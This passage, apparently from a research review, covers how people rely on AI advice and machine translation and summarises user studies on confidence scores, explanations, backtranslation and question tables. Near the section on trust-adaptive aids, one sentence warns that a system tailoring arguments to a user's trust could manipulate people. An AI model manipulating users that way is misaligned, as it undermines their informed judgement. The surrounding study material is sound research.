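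The researchers chose the passages so that 11 of the 16 contained an error that would produce a wrong answer. Someone who accepted every translation would have scored 5 × 12 − 11 × 6 = −6, and someone who requested a professional translation of every sentence would have scored 0. Participants averaged about 45, so they could tell good translations from bad ones to some extent. Their average was still far below the best possible score, which would have been 159 if every passage had four sentences and at most one serious error.

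As they went along, participants tended to get more questions right, score more points and come closer to the best possible score for each passage. People with intermediate French improved fastest, possibly because those with fluent French did well from the start. People with only basic French hardly improved. Their scores per question tended to fall because they requested more and more sentences to avoid the penalty, without learning which sentences they needed to be careful about.

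The link with knowledge of French is probably weaker than it looks. The researchers first grouped participants by how they rated their own French, then moved some of them up or down according to how well they judged translation quality in a separate task. People who were good at spotting bad translations could therefore end up in a higher group, which would improve the higher groups' performance on the main task whatever their French. Some of the improvement with practice may also have come from getting used to the scoring, since no comparison group practised without seeing their results.

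People mostly learned to notice surface features. They improved most with incomplete or unnatural English and with errors caused by noise or similar-sounding words. Many were already wary of rare words and names. Participants made little progress with errors related to the topic, even though the system translated passages about sport worse than passages about science. They most often named unnaturally literal translation as a sign of error. Practice therefore strengthened their use of a cue they already used, which does not help with a fluent sentence that has the wrong meaning.

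One group of 15 participants also saw a transcript of the French, produced by the same system. This showed what the system had taken the speaker to be saying, so a participant who knew some French could compare it with the recording. The average scores were:

| | Basic French | Intermediate French | Fluent French | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transcript | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 46.9 |
| Transcript | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 49.8 |

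Overall, the transcript made a difference of only three points. The researchers report a large, statistically significant gain among people with intermediate French, but it comes from comparing six people with five others. Fluent participants did worse with the transcript, perhaps because reading it distracted them from the recording. Another 15 participants saw likely errors highlighted in the English text. They had the highest share of right answers, 70%, but the lowest average score, 38.5, because they often requested a professional translation of highlighted text.

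Han and colleagues provide reasonable evidence that people with some knowledge of a language can improve quickly when they see the results of their decisions. The evidence that transcripts help is much weaker, and nobody has shown that the improvement lasts or carries over to other languages.

### Teaching people about errors

A more direct approach is to show people their own mistakes and the system's. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 249 people who answered difficult logic questions with advice from an AI system. Everyone answered six questions, then four, then six more. For some participants, the middle four were a tutorial that showed the right answer and the AI's advice after each question. If they had chosen wrongly, it also explained why the right answer was right and theirs was not. The others answered the same four questions without feedback.

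The researchers also asked people to estimate how many questions they had got right in each set of six. Those who overestimated themselves tended to rely on the AI too little. The tutorial made their estimates more accurate and their reliance more appropriate. Among people who had underestimated themselves, estimates also became more accurate, but reliance became significantly less appropriate and they got fewer questions right. Across all participants, the improvement in appropriate reliance was not statistically significant.

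He, Kuiper and Gadiraju suggest that the underestimators may have come to think they were better than the AI because they learned how well they had done. Luck may also explain part of the pattern. People who have an unlucky first set are more likely to count as overestimators, and will probably do better on the next set with or without a tutorial. The reverse is true of people with a lucky first set. Comparing the same people before and after the tutorial cannot separate these shifts from its effects, which would require a comparison with similar people who did not take it.

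*To Err Is AI!* tested a more active kind of training, called debugging, with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. During the training, participants worked through eight reviews, each with the AI's verdict and coloured highlights on the words that had influenced it most. They corrected any highlights that seemed wrong and said whether they agreed with the verdict. They then found out whether the verdict was right and which highlights they had missed. Some participants saw the AI's best work first, some saw its worst first, and some saw the reviews in random order. A control group had no training.

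The training did not improve people's estimates of the AI's performance or make their reliance more appropriate. It made them rely on the AI less, and the researchers think this may be because they saw its weaknesses early.

In both kinds of training, the AI was wrong half the time, on tutorial questions in the logic experiment and on reviews in the debugging exercise. On the other logic questions, it was wrong only a third of the time. Training needs enough errors for people to learn from, but participants who took these examples as typical would have concluded that the AI was worse than it was. They could then rely less on its correct advice as well as its wrong advice.

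### Machine translation literacy

Researchers use the term machine translation literacy for the knowledge people need to use these systems well, including what the systems do well, where they fail and what the consequences might be. Xiao and colleagues add that many users don't appreciate how difficult and risky translation is, whoever does it. Most efforts to teach this literacy have taken place in universities, while most users have no training in it.

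The museum study suggests that a short simulation might help. At the end, participants rated their willingness to use the translator again on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.00 among people who had seen harmless adequacy errors (errors of meaning), 2.90 among those who had seen misleading ones and then found out they had been misled, and 2.81 among those who had seen fluency errors. The first average was significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. The differences were small, and the researchers did not check whether participants used translation apps differently afterwards. Many visitors asked the staff why the system made mistakes, although people who volunteer for a study at a language museum are probably more curious about this than most.

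A general reluctance to use machine translation leads people to reject good translations along with bad ones, so it is not the same as literacy.

### When people rarely find out what was wrong

Everyday use provides much less feedback than these experiments. Suppose 5% of a hospital's machine-translated discharge sheets contain a serious error, and the physician learns of one error in ten. After 200 sheets, ten patients will have taken home a serious error, and she will have learned of one, on average. Han and colleagues' participants dealt with 11 serious errors in 16 passages, and their scores reflected each one they missed.

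The errors that people hear about are also unlikely to be typical. For example, if 20 of 100 errors make the Chinese hard to read and the other 80 leave it fluent but wrong, patients might report all 20 of the hard-to-read ones, because they can see that something is wrong, but only four of the fluent ones. The physician would then hear about 24 errors, 20 of which (83%) involved hard-to-read Chinese. If she concluded from this that fluent translations are generally safe, she would be wrong, and more experience of the same kind would make her more confident in that conclusion.

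Practice on material with known answers avoids this problem, because people find out about errors they would otherwise miss. A hospital could take old discharge sheets that already have professional translations, run the English through its current system, and ask bilingual staff to mark the serious errors. Physicians could then decide which machine translations they would have given to patients and see which serious errors they had missed. To avoid the distortion in the Delft experiments, the hospital would also need to tell the physicians how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

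Such practice might help physicians who know some of the patient's language to improve as Han and colleagues found. Those who know none of it could still learn that a smooth translation may be wrong, and which features of their own English tend to cause translation errors, such as abbreviations and drug names. But no study here suggests that practice would enable them to spot an error in a fluent translation they cannot read.

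## Do accuracy figures, confidence scores, explanations and pauses help people decide?

Without help, people often miss errors in fluent output and may never learn of them, so designers have tried adding aids. Some aids show the system's overall accuracy, a confidence score for each output, or an explanation of that output. Others make the user slow down. Most experiments on these aids use questions with known answers, such as diagnoses or loan applications.

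Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, gives a simple model of the user's choice. Suppose the user thinks the system has a probability Pm of being right and puts their own chance at Ph. A right decision gains R and a wrong one loses L. Relying on the system is then worth PmR − (1 − Pm)L, and relying on oneself is worth PhR − (1 − Ph)L. The difference is

(Pm − Ph)(R + L),

so the user should follow the system whenever Pm is greater than Ph. An aid that raises Pm equally for every output makes people accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice. To improve case-by-case decisions, it has to raise Pm more when the system is right than when it is wrong.

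A useful test is therefore the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Someone who follows 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice has a gap of 30 points. If an aid raises both rates by 15 points, they rely on the system more but are no better at telling when it is wrong.

### Overall accuracy

Users can learn from an accuracy figure whether a system is generally better than they are. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested the effect of such figures on 1,994 people with the speed-dating task that Lu and Yin later used. Some participants read that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others saw no figure. The researchers had built real models with these accuracies but chose 40 dates on which all the models made the same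 predictions, so only the figure differed.

People who were told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate adopted its predictions more often than the other participants did. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 dates, and after that the stated accuracy accounted for only 1.4% of the variation. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

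In another experiment, with 1,042 people, the model was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the early dates. Participants who had seen it be right more often followed it more afterwards, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. An exploratory analysis suggested that people generally came to trust the model more if it had outperformed them, which is the comparison in Liao's formula.

Telling people how accurate a system is sometimes has no detectable effect on how much they rely on it. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) asked 281 people to decide on ten loan applications, before and after seeing a system's advice. One group saw only the advice, another also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third read the figure with a comparison, such as that this was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality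 of French trains. Neither the figure nor the comparisons significantly changed how much people relied on the system. Final accuracy was 54% with advice alone and 55% with the figure, but significantly lower, at 48%, with a comparison.

The two studies are more consistent than they first appear, because in the speed-dating experiment figures of 60% and 70% also had little effect compared with no figure, and 75% is close to that range. Another drawback of comparisons is that people's existing views of the thing compared can carry over to the system. One participant distrusted the system because they distrusted weather forecasts.

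The system gave the right advice on seven of the ten loans, so participants would have done better by following it every time. He and colleagues suspect that participants overestimated their own skill (in Liao's terms, their Ph was too high). In a small pilot, people working without advice got only 43% right. If the researchers are correct, explaining the system's accuracy more clearly would not be enough, because people would also need to know their own accuracy.

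Even a user who understands both figures can only use them to choose a general policy. Suppose a person is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, the system is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 questions they will disagree on about 42, and the system will be right on about 36 of those. The figures justify following the system on all 42, but don't help the person find the six it gets wrong.

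### Confidence in each output

Many models calculate a probability for each possible answer and choose the most probable one. A confidence score shows the user the probability of the chosen answer. Unlike an overall accuracy figure, it changes from case to case, so the user can accept answers with high scores and check the others more carefully.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), an early experiment, found that people switched to the system's answer more often when its confidence score was high than when it was low or missing. But Liao notes that scores help much less when the person and the system are unsure about the same cases, which happens often.

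Suppose a person and a system answer the same 100 questions. Each gets 90% right on the 50 they find easy and 60% right on the 50 they find hard, or 75% overall. If the questions that are hard for one are easy for the other, a person who follows the system only when its confidence score is high will get 90% right. If both find the same questions hard, a person who does this will get 75% right, no better than either alone.

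People also have to understand a confidence score. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) tested ways of presenting it on 50 people without medical training, who judged whether 15 skin images showed cancer. The AI was right on 12 of them. Some participants saw no score, some saw the model's raw percentage, and some saw a percentage corrected to match the model's real success rate more closely. A fourth group saw the corrected score as a frequency: in 100 samples like this one, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

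The frequency group was the only one in which people switched more often when the model was more confident. This result needs confirmation, because each group had only about a dozen people and the analysis treated repeated answers from the same person as independent. The wording could also mislead, since someone who overlooked the 72 might think the chance of a benign result was 51% instead of 71% (51 out of 72).

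None of the scores reduced over-reliance. When participants answered correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they switched to it in 8 of 18 cases without a score, 12 of 24 with the raw percentage, 14 of 23 with the corrected percentage and 12 of 21 with the frequency. These differences were not statistically significant. One of the AI's mistakes shows why confidence scores may not help. The AI classified a cancer as benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had recognised it as cancer, and following the score would have led them to abandon a correct answer.

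A later and larger experiment, reported in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), measured how much such mismatches matter. In it, 184 people answered 20 difficult logic puzzles. After each answer, they saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The advice was scripted and was right half the time. On eight puzzles the label matched the advice, with high confidence when it was right or low confidence when it was wrong. On seven the reverse was true, and on the other five the confidence was medium.

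The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence labels matched its accuracy and by 2 points when they did not. People tended to accept wrong advice labeled high-confidence and reject right advice labeled low-confidence. Yet they hardly noticed which labels were misleading. On a four-point scale, they rated the advice's usefulness at 2.21 with matching labels and 2.09 with mismatched ones. Their ratings varied more with the level of confidence, averaging 2.48 for high and 1.87 for low.

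A real system is unlikely to achieve the full 20-point gain. Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels calibrated, but they were more informative than calibration requires, because they separated right from wrong advice perfectly. An ordinary calibrated system is wrong one time in ten when it gives a confidence of 90%. The matching and mismatched labels also appeared on different puzzles, which may account for part of the difference.

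### Confidence expressed in words

Chatbots usually show no confidence score, so users have to judge confidence from the wording of the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these judgements with the models' internal probabilities. Participants read a question and a model's answer with its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The multiple-choice questions were on academic and professional subjects that most participants knew little about.

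The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
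| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models therefore had useful information about their own errors that their explanations did not convey. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers had the models begin their answers with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident in an answer when its wording was more confident. When the researchers looked only at responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and separated right answers from wrong ones better. This analysis simulated a system that always matches its wording to its confidence, but no participant used one.

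On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. Better wording did not make these answers more accurate. Participants could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to improve on it. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the model in the same cases.

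The models in this experiment are old, and newer ones may word their answers differently. But wording can only convey the information in a model's internal confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that on general tasks, newer agents' confidence ratings were no better than older agents' at separating successes from failures, so there may be a limit to how much careful wording can help.

### Explanations

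An explanation is supposed to show users how a system reached its answer so they can spot mistakes in the reasoning, but it may instead persuade them that the answer is right. Bansal and colleagues (2021) observed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations could promote blind trust in a system. Liao points out that signs of error in an explanation are hard to detect, and that people may lack the ability or motivation to look for them.

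The length of an explanation can persuade readers even when its content doesn't help them. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one, and some with only a statement of confidence. Readers were more confident that an answer was right when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

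More recent results are not much more encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the 2026 experiment described earlier, explanations led people to accept more correct advice but not to reject more wrong advice.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check. On this view, people who accept wrong advice are not necessarily careless, because checking takes time and effort and most checks find no error.

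Suppose a share e of the outputs is wrong, a check catches a share c of the errors, and each error that gets through costs the user L. Checking an output then saves

ecL

on average, and is worth doing only if it costs less than that. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a check catches 80% of the errors, and each missed error costs an hour, a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes. A user who has to spend ten minutes on each check is better off without it, while one who can do it in 30 seconds should check everything.

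This helps explain why many explanations fail. A paragraph of reasons for a diagnosis takes time to read, and the doctor must still examine the evidence to see whether the reasons are sound. But if an AI summary of a patient's record links each statement to the relevant line, the doctor can compare the two in seconds. Zhou and colleagues found that people missed few errors in answers that were simple to check, which is consistent with this argument.

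Making checks easier can only help so much, partly because each check saves less time as a system improves. If only 1% of outputs are wrong in the example above, a check saves less than half a minute on average. The person who checks may also not be the one harmed by an error. A physician may think it sensible to skip a ten-minute check, although the patient bears most of the risk.

### Pauses and aids that adapt to trust

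Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such measures, known as cognitive forcing functions, reduced over-reliance. For example, a system can delay its advice or make the user wait before giving a final answer. Asking people to decide before they see the advice serves a similar purpose. The speed-dating, loan, skin-cancer and puzzle experiments all did this, so even participants who received no other aid had to think for themselves first. The results may be different for people who see the system's answer straight away.

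*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether aids work better if they appear only when people trust a system too much or too little. Participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI that gave an answer and a confidence score. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors chose between four diagnoses. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

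The doctors over-relied more when their trust was high, accepting 26% of the wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own first answer, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They under-relied more when their trust was low, rejecting 68% of the correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers tried two kinds of pause with laypeople. When trust was above 8, participants had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could answer, which reduced over-reliance and improved their decisions. When trust was below 5, they waited ten seconds for the advice while a false message said the AI was thinking, which had little effect. A pause gives people time to use what they know, so it won't help those with no relevant knowledge.

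Explanations worked better when they were chosen according to how much participants trusted the AI. Participants saw reasons why the AI's answer might be right when their trust was low, and reasons why it might be wrong when their trust was high. Each type of explanation improved accuracy in the situations it was meant for, among both laypeople and doctors. Always showing the supporting reasons was less effective and made the doctors less accurate.

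The researchers then replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and compared 30 people who received these explanations with 30 who did not. The results below cover the science questions on which a participant with high or low trust had first disagreed with the model:

| | No explanations | Explanations that depended on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were right | 58.4% | 67.8% |
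| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Across both levels of trust, the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance added up to 83.5% without explanations and 68.2% with them. Subtracting each total from 100% gives the gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice. The gap was 16.5 percentage points without explanations and 31.8 points with them, so people who saw explanations were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more cautious or more trusting.

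The comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one. The researchers assigned people to groups at random but compared only the moments when trust was high or low, and earlier explanations could affect who reached those levels and when. The method also requires people to report their trust after every decision, which few would do in everyday work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's past interactions instead, but none of their methods identified high or low trust accurately. Outside an experiment, people often don't learn the right answer, so their trust may develop differently.

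A system that chooses arguments to suit the user's state of mind could also use those arguments to manipulate people. The researchers recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

### What the successful aids have in common

Liao describes meta-analysis in this field as still limited, and much of the research concerns older classification systems, not chatbots. Across the experiments, aids seemed to work when they helped people tell right outputs from wrong ones and people had a good enough alternative to the outputs they rejected, although none of the experiments tested this directly.

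When confidence labels on the logic puzzles matched the advice, they met the first part and raised accuracy by 20 points. The second part matters less when the aid leads people to accept correct advice, because the system then supplies the answer. In a pilot for that experiment, people solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so they could gain a lot from good advice that they could recognise.

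When an aid leads people to reject an answer, they need a better one. Participants in the trust experiments could often find one themselves, since the laypeople were right 67% of the time without advice and the doctors 74%. Most readers in the language-model experiment could not, which is probably why better information about the model's confidence did not improve their answers. Similarly, if the physician with the Chinese discharge sheet learns that the sentence about "clonazepam bridge" is probably wrong, she can't correct the Chinese, but she can rewrite the English or call an interpreter. If she can't do either before the patient leaves, the warning only gives her a reason to withhold the sentence.

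## How can someone check a translation they cannot read?

A physician who reads no Chinese can judge a discharge sheet translated into Chinese only through information she does understand, which software can provide in three main ways. Quality estimation predicts how good the translation is. Backtranslation translates it back into English. A question table compares answers drawn from the original English with answers drawn from the backtranslation.

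### Quality estimation

A quality estimation system assesses a translation against its source text, without a human translation for comparison. Some return a single score, while others mark the words that are likely to be wrong and may label each error as minor, major or critical. Developers usually train these systems on translations that people have scored or marked for errors.

Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, built a simple tool for spotting errors in translations from English into Czech and Estonian. It classified each translated word as good or bad using the probability that the translation system had given to that word and its neighbours, the average probability across the sentence, and the length of the word. A second program then traced each bad word back to the English that had produced it and highlighted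 that text in red, so that an author who knew no Czech could see which part of the sentence to rewrite.

This method works only if the translation system gives its mistakes a low probability. The researchers suspected that these probabilities were not informative enough about the most serious errors, such as wrong numbers and names. If the system mistranslates "one tablet" as "two tablets" and gives that translation a high probability, the method will not highlight the dose.

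Errors were also rare, which made the results look better than they were. For the best Czech system, the classifier labelled 77% of words correctly, mostly because most words were good, but its F1 score for bad words was only 0.14 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged words that are wrong with the share of wrong words that are flagged, so at least one of those shares was 14% or lower.

Newer systems such as xCOMET compare the meaning of the two texts, so they can in principle catch mistakes that the translation system made with high confidence. But the physician can't tell from a score of 0.8 whether the dose is right. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) notes that people without expertise find such numbers hard to interpret. It also cites research from 2010 in which users disliked having suspect translations hidden and preferred a warning.

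### Backtranslation

Backtranslation gives the author a text to read instead of a score. According to Savoldi and colleagues, people often do it by hand, pasting the translation back into the same app. But the author sees only the original and the final English, and either the translation out of English or the one back into it could have gone wrong.

Suppose a physician writes "Dress the wound every day" and wants to give it to a Spanish-speaking patient. Here are two translations she might get:

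| Spanish translation | What it means to the patient | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|
| Vista la herida todos los días | Put clothes on the wound every day | Dress the wound every day |
| Cure la herida todos los días | Clean and bandage the wound every day | Cure the wound every day |

The first translation is wrong, but the backtranslation hides the error because the English verb "dress" covers both clothes and bandages. The second is right, but the Spanish verb "curar" can mean either treating or curing a wound, and the backtranslation used the wrong meaning. A physician who trusted the backtranslations would hand over the wrong sentence and reject the right one. Backtranslating with a different system would not help with the first sentence, since "dress" is the natural translation of "vestir".

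Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, found examples of both problems. One system translated "tit for tat" into meaningless Portuguese and then back into a perfect "tit for tat". It also translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into acceptable Italian, which came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". Somers added that we would not expect even two human translators, one working in each direction, to reproduce the original wording.

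Somers then tested whether backtranslations could at least indicate translation quality over longer texts. Five free online systems translated four texts of about 100 sentences each, then translated the results back. The BLEU scores of the translations and backtranslations were almost unrelated (r = −0.04). A second measure gave a correlation of 0.61, which he still considered too low to be useful. Poor translations often produced backtranslations with good scores, because systems that could not analyse a sentence translated it word by word, and many of the original words then reappeared in the backtranslation. Scores on both measures rise when words match, even if the sentence makes no sense, so Somers accepted that human judges might have found a closer link between the quality of the translations and that of the backtranslations.

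The systems of 2005 are long out of date. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, argue that a high-quality system is unlikely to hide errors when it translates back. At worst, they expect it to introduce new ones, which would make people too cautious but not lead them to miss a critical error. This seems right for many errors. If the Spanish omits "every day", a good backtranslation will omit it too. The argument is weaker for words with two meanings, as in the wound example, because there an accurate backtranslation hides the mistake.

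Even when the backtranslation reveals an error, the author has to notice it. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 English speakers an English text beside a second text prepared in advance. The researchers told participants that the second text was the first one translated into Chinese and back. One version of the second text was an easy-to-read paraphrase by ChatGPT, and the other was the same paraphrase after a researcher had restored some of the missing content.

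For simple stories, participants rated the more complete version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words, the difference was only 0.02, although the easy version kept far less of the original vocabulary. Participants rated only overall quality, so some may have noticed the missing content but valued the easier reading. The two versions were also rated at different times, so participants were not randomly assigned to a version. Still, the result suggests that having both texts on the screen is not enough for readers to notice missing content when the original is hard to follow, as discharge instructions can be.

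### Does backtranslation lead to better translations?

A writer who sees a problem in the backtranslation can reword the original and try again. In a study of 52 people, nearly all of them native English speakers, Zouhar and colleagues tested whether this helps. Participants saw screenshots of web forms containing a message, such as a special request to a hotel. They wrote the message in English, watched the system translate it into Czech or Estonian, and reworded it until they were satisfied. For each message, the researchers randomly chose whether to provide a backtranslation, red highlights on doubtful words, suggested rewordings, or some combination of these. Participants rated their confidence in each finished translation from 1 to 5, and native speakers of Czech and Estonian later rated its quality.

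Across 2,486 finished messages, backtranslation raised confidence by 0.6 points but made no significant difference to quality. Suggested rewordings raised confidence by less, and quality stayed the same or fell slightly. The highlights did not appear to be useful. Overall, the correlation between confidence and quality was only 0.14, so confidence accounted for about 2% of the variation in quality. This may be partly because most of the translations were good, so quality varied little.

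The drafts that participants abandoned help explain why quality did not improve. When people had only a backtranslation to help them, their final translations matched their own English more closely than earlier drafts had, by 0.33 points on a five-point scale. But their English had moved away from the original message by 0.24 points. The translation's match with the original message therefore improved by only 0.10 points, which was not significant. (The raters may have counted some harmless rewording as a change of meaning.)

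Some rewordings improved the translation, and others made it worse. One participant wrote "I teach my son English", and the Czech version used the word for an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" fixed it. Another participant replaced "has expired" with "is out of date" in a question about an identity card, and the Czech became ungrammatical and suggested that the card was obsolete.

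The extra confidence may have been justified, since the translations averaged 4.19 out of 5 for overall quality. However, the experiment was about rewriting messages and did not test whether backtranslation helps people decide which translations to send.

### Question tables

A question table breaks the comparison into specific points, so the author does not have to find the differences alone. Ki and colleagues designed AskQE to produce such a table automatically. A language model first lists the separate facts in the source sentence, and a second model removes any that contradict that sentence. A language model then writes questions about the remaining facts, usually three or four per sentence, and answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the backtranslation. If the two answers differ, the translation may be wrong.

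For example, suppose the source is "Take one tablet twice a day for seven days" and the backtranslation is "Take two tablets once a day for seven days". The table might look like this:

| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the backtranslation |
|---|---|---|
| How many tablets should the patient take each time? | One | Two |
| How often should the patient take them? | Twice a day | Once a day |
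| For how long? | Seven days | Seven days |

The two sentences share most of their words, so a hurried reader could easily miss the change, but the table makes it obvious. It also shows which instruction the patient would get wrong. The paper compares this to the teach-back method, in which a physician asks patients to explain the instructions in their own words.

The second set of answers comes from a backtranslation, so the table has the same weaknesses as backtranslation. If the wrong Spanish for "Dress the wound every day" translates back into the same English sentence, every answer will match. The table can also miss an error that none of the questions covers. AskQE had difficulty detecting changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". The table can also wrongly suggest an error when two answers mean the same thing but use different words.

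AskQE separated serious errors from trivial ones much less clearly when the errors were real than when they were inserted on purpose. In the first test, GPT-4o inserted one error at a time into human translations of COVID-19 material in five languages. On average, 68% of the answers matched exactly when the error was a spelling mistake and 38% when it changed the meaning. The second test used biomedical translations with natural errors, which professional translators had marked. There, 43% of answers matched exactly in the translations with the mildest ratings and 38% in those with critical errors.

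Ki and colleagues also simulated decisions about whether to accept the biomedical translations. AskQE's best version matched the decision implied by the professional marks 75.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a score of similarity between the source and backtranslation, and 63.8% for xCOMET's score. But accepting every translation might have scored nearly as well as AskQE. A rule that tolerated up to five mismatched answers scored 74.2%, and it probably accepted most of the translations, since they had only 3.4 questions each on average. A stricter rule that tolerated only one mismatch scored 42.2%, presumably because it rejected so many good translations.

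### Four aids compared

*Should I Share this Translation?*, described earlier, examined how people use a question table, which a simulation can't show. Ki and colleagues gave each of their 73 English-speaking participants one of four aids and analysed the results of 72, 18 per aid. Each participant judged 20 translations before and after seeing the aid. Bilingual annotators considered ten of the translations safe to share and ten in need of review by a bilingual person first.

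Two of the aids assessed the translation for the reader, which the researchers call explicit feedback. One coloured the doubtful Spanish words by the severity xCOMET assigned to each error, and the other was a short explanation by the language model Llama 3 of how good the translation was. The remaining two, a backtranslation by Google Translate and an AskQE question table, let people compare the texts and judge the translation themselves, which the researchers call implicit feedback.

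Over-reliance here is a switch from a right decision to a wrong one. The last two columns show how often people with each aid accepted translations that were safe and held back those that were not:

| Aid | Accuracy before | Accuracy with aid | Over-reliance | Safe ones accepted | Unsafe ones held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 84.8% | 68.7% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
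| Model's explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 75.3% | 54.6% |

All the aids except error highlights improved accuracy significantly. Users of the question table had the highest final accuracy, but they also started out ahead. They gained 10.6 percentage points, while backtranslation users gained 11.3, and the difference in final accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant. The study therefore does not show that a question table is better than a plain backtranslation.

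There is stronger evidence that comparing works better than receiving a verdict. When people changed their decision, the change was right 72% of the time after they saw a backtranslation and 71% after a question table, but only 59% after either of the verdict aids. People who saw the model's explanations changed their decisions most often. They held back nearly as many unsafe translations as people with question tables, but they also rejected 29% of the safe ones, slightly more than the 27% that participants overall had rejected without any aid.

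Ki and colleagues think that the comparison aids worked better because they left the judgement to the user, but there are other possible explanations. Error highlights marked Spanish words that participants could not read, and one participant complained that the aid did not show what those words meant. People also found highlights the most mentally tiring of the four aids. The explanations depended on Llama 3's assessment of the Spanish, and a better model might have persuaded fewer people to reject good translations. The question table did not leave the judgement entirely to the user either. It showed matching answers in orange and differing ones in blue, and one participant reported double-checking whenever an answer was blue, much like responding to a warning.

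The groups were also small, with only 18 people making each group's 360 decisions. The reported standard errors are about what one would get by treating those decisions as independent. The paper also gives wider 95% confidence intervals, which seem to allow for each person making many decisions. These run from 68.3% to 84.7% for the question table and from 63.1% to 75.6% for the explanation, so the question table's advantage is less certain than it appears from the headline comparison. The question-table group also had significantly higher confidence-weighted accuracy than the error-highlights group before seeing any aid (0.282 against 0.156), so part of the later difference between these groups may be due to differences between the participants.

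The kind of error in the material favoured the comparison aids. GPT-4o had inserted the errors into good human translations, mostly by changing or omitting a word or phrase, and a backtranslation usually reveals such changes. The AskQE results on biomedical texts suggest that errors a translation system makes by itself may be harder to see. The study also covered only English to Spanish, which current systems translate well. Half of the translations were unsafe, probably a far higher share than in ordinary use, and the value of an imperfect warning depends on how common errors are.

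Even with the best aid, participants judged 31% of the unsafe translations safe to share. A question table or backtranslation can therefore help a physician find some errors, but finding none does not show that the translation is safe.

### Readers who know only the language of the translation

Unlike the physician, the patient who takes the Chinese sheet home can read the translation but not the English original, so a backtranslation into English would not help her. The visitors who knew no Spanish in the museum study by Xiao and colleagues were in the same position.

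Ki and colleagues did not test readers who do not understand English, but they suggest how the aids would have to change for them. Error highlights could stay as they are and would probably be more useful, because a patient who saw the dose highlighted would know what to ask about. Explanations would have to be in the patient's language. The questions in a question table would have to come from a backtranslated text instead of the original, since the reader could not understand questions or answers in English.

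A patient who has the English text can also run it through a second translation system and compare the two Chinese versions. If they give different doses, the patient has good reason to call the hospital. A similar approach helped intelligence analysts in Martindale's tests, though two systems can make the same mistake. Savoldi and colleagues mention tools that let readers look up words in a dictionary or ask a chatbot about the translation, but they are unsure whether language models are reliable enough for this.

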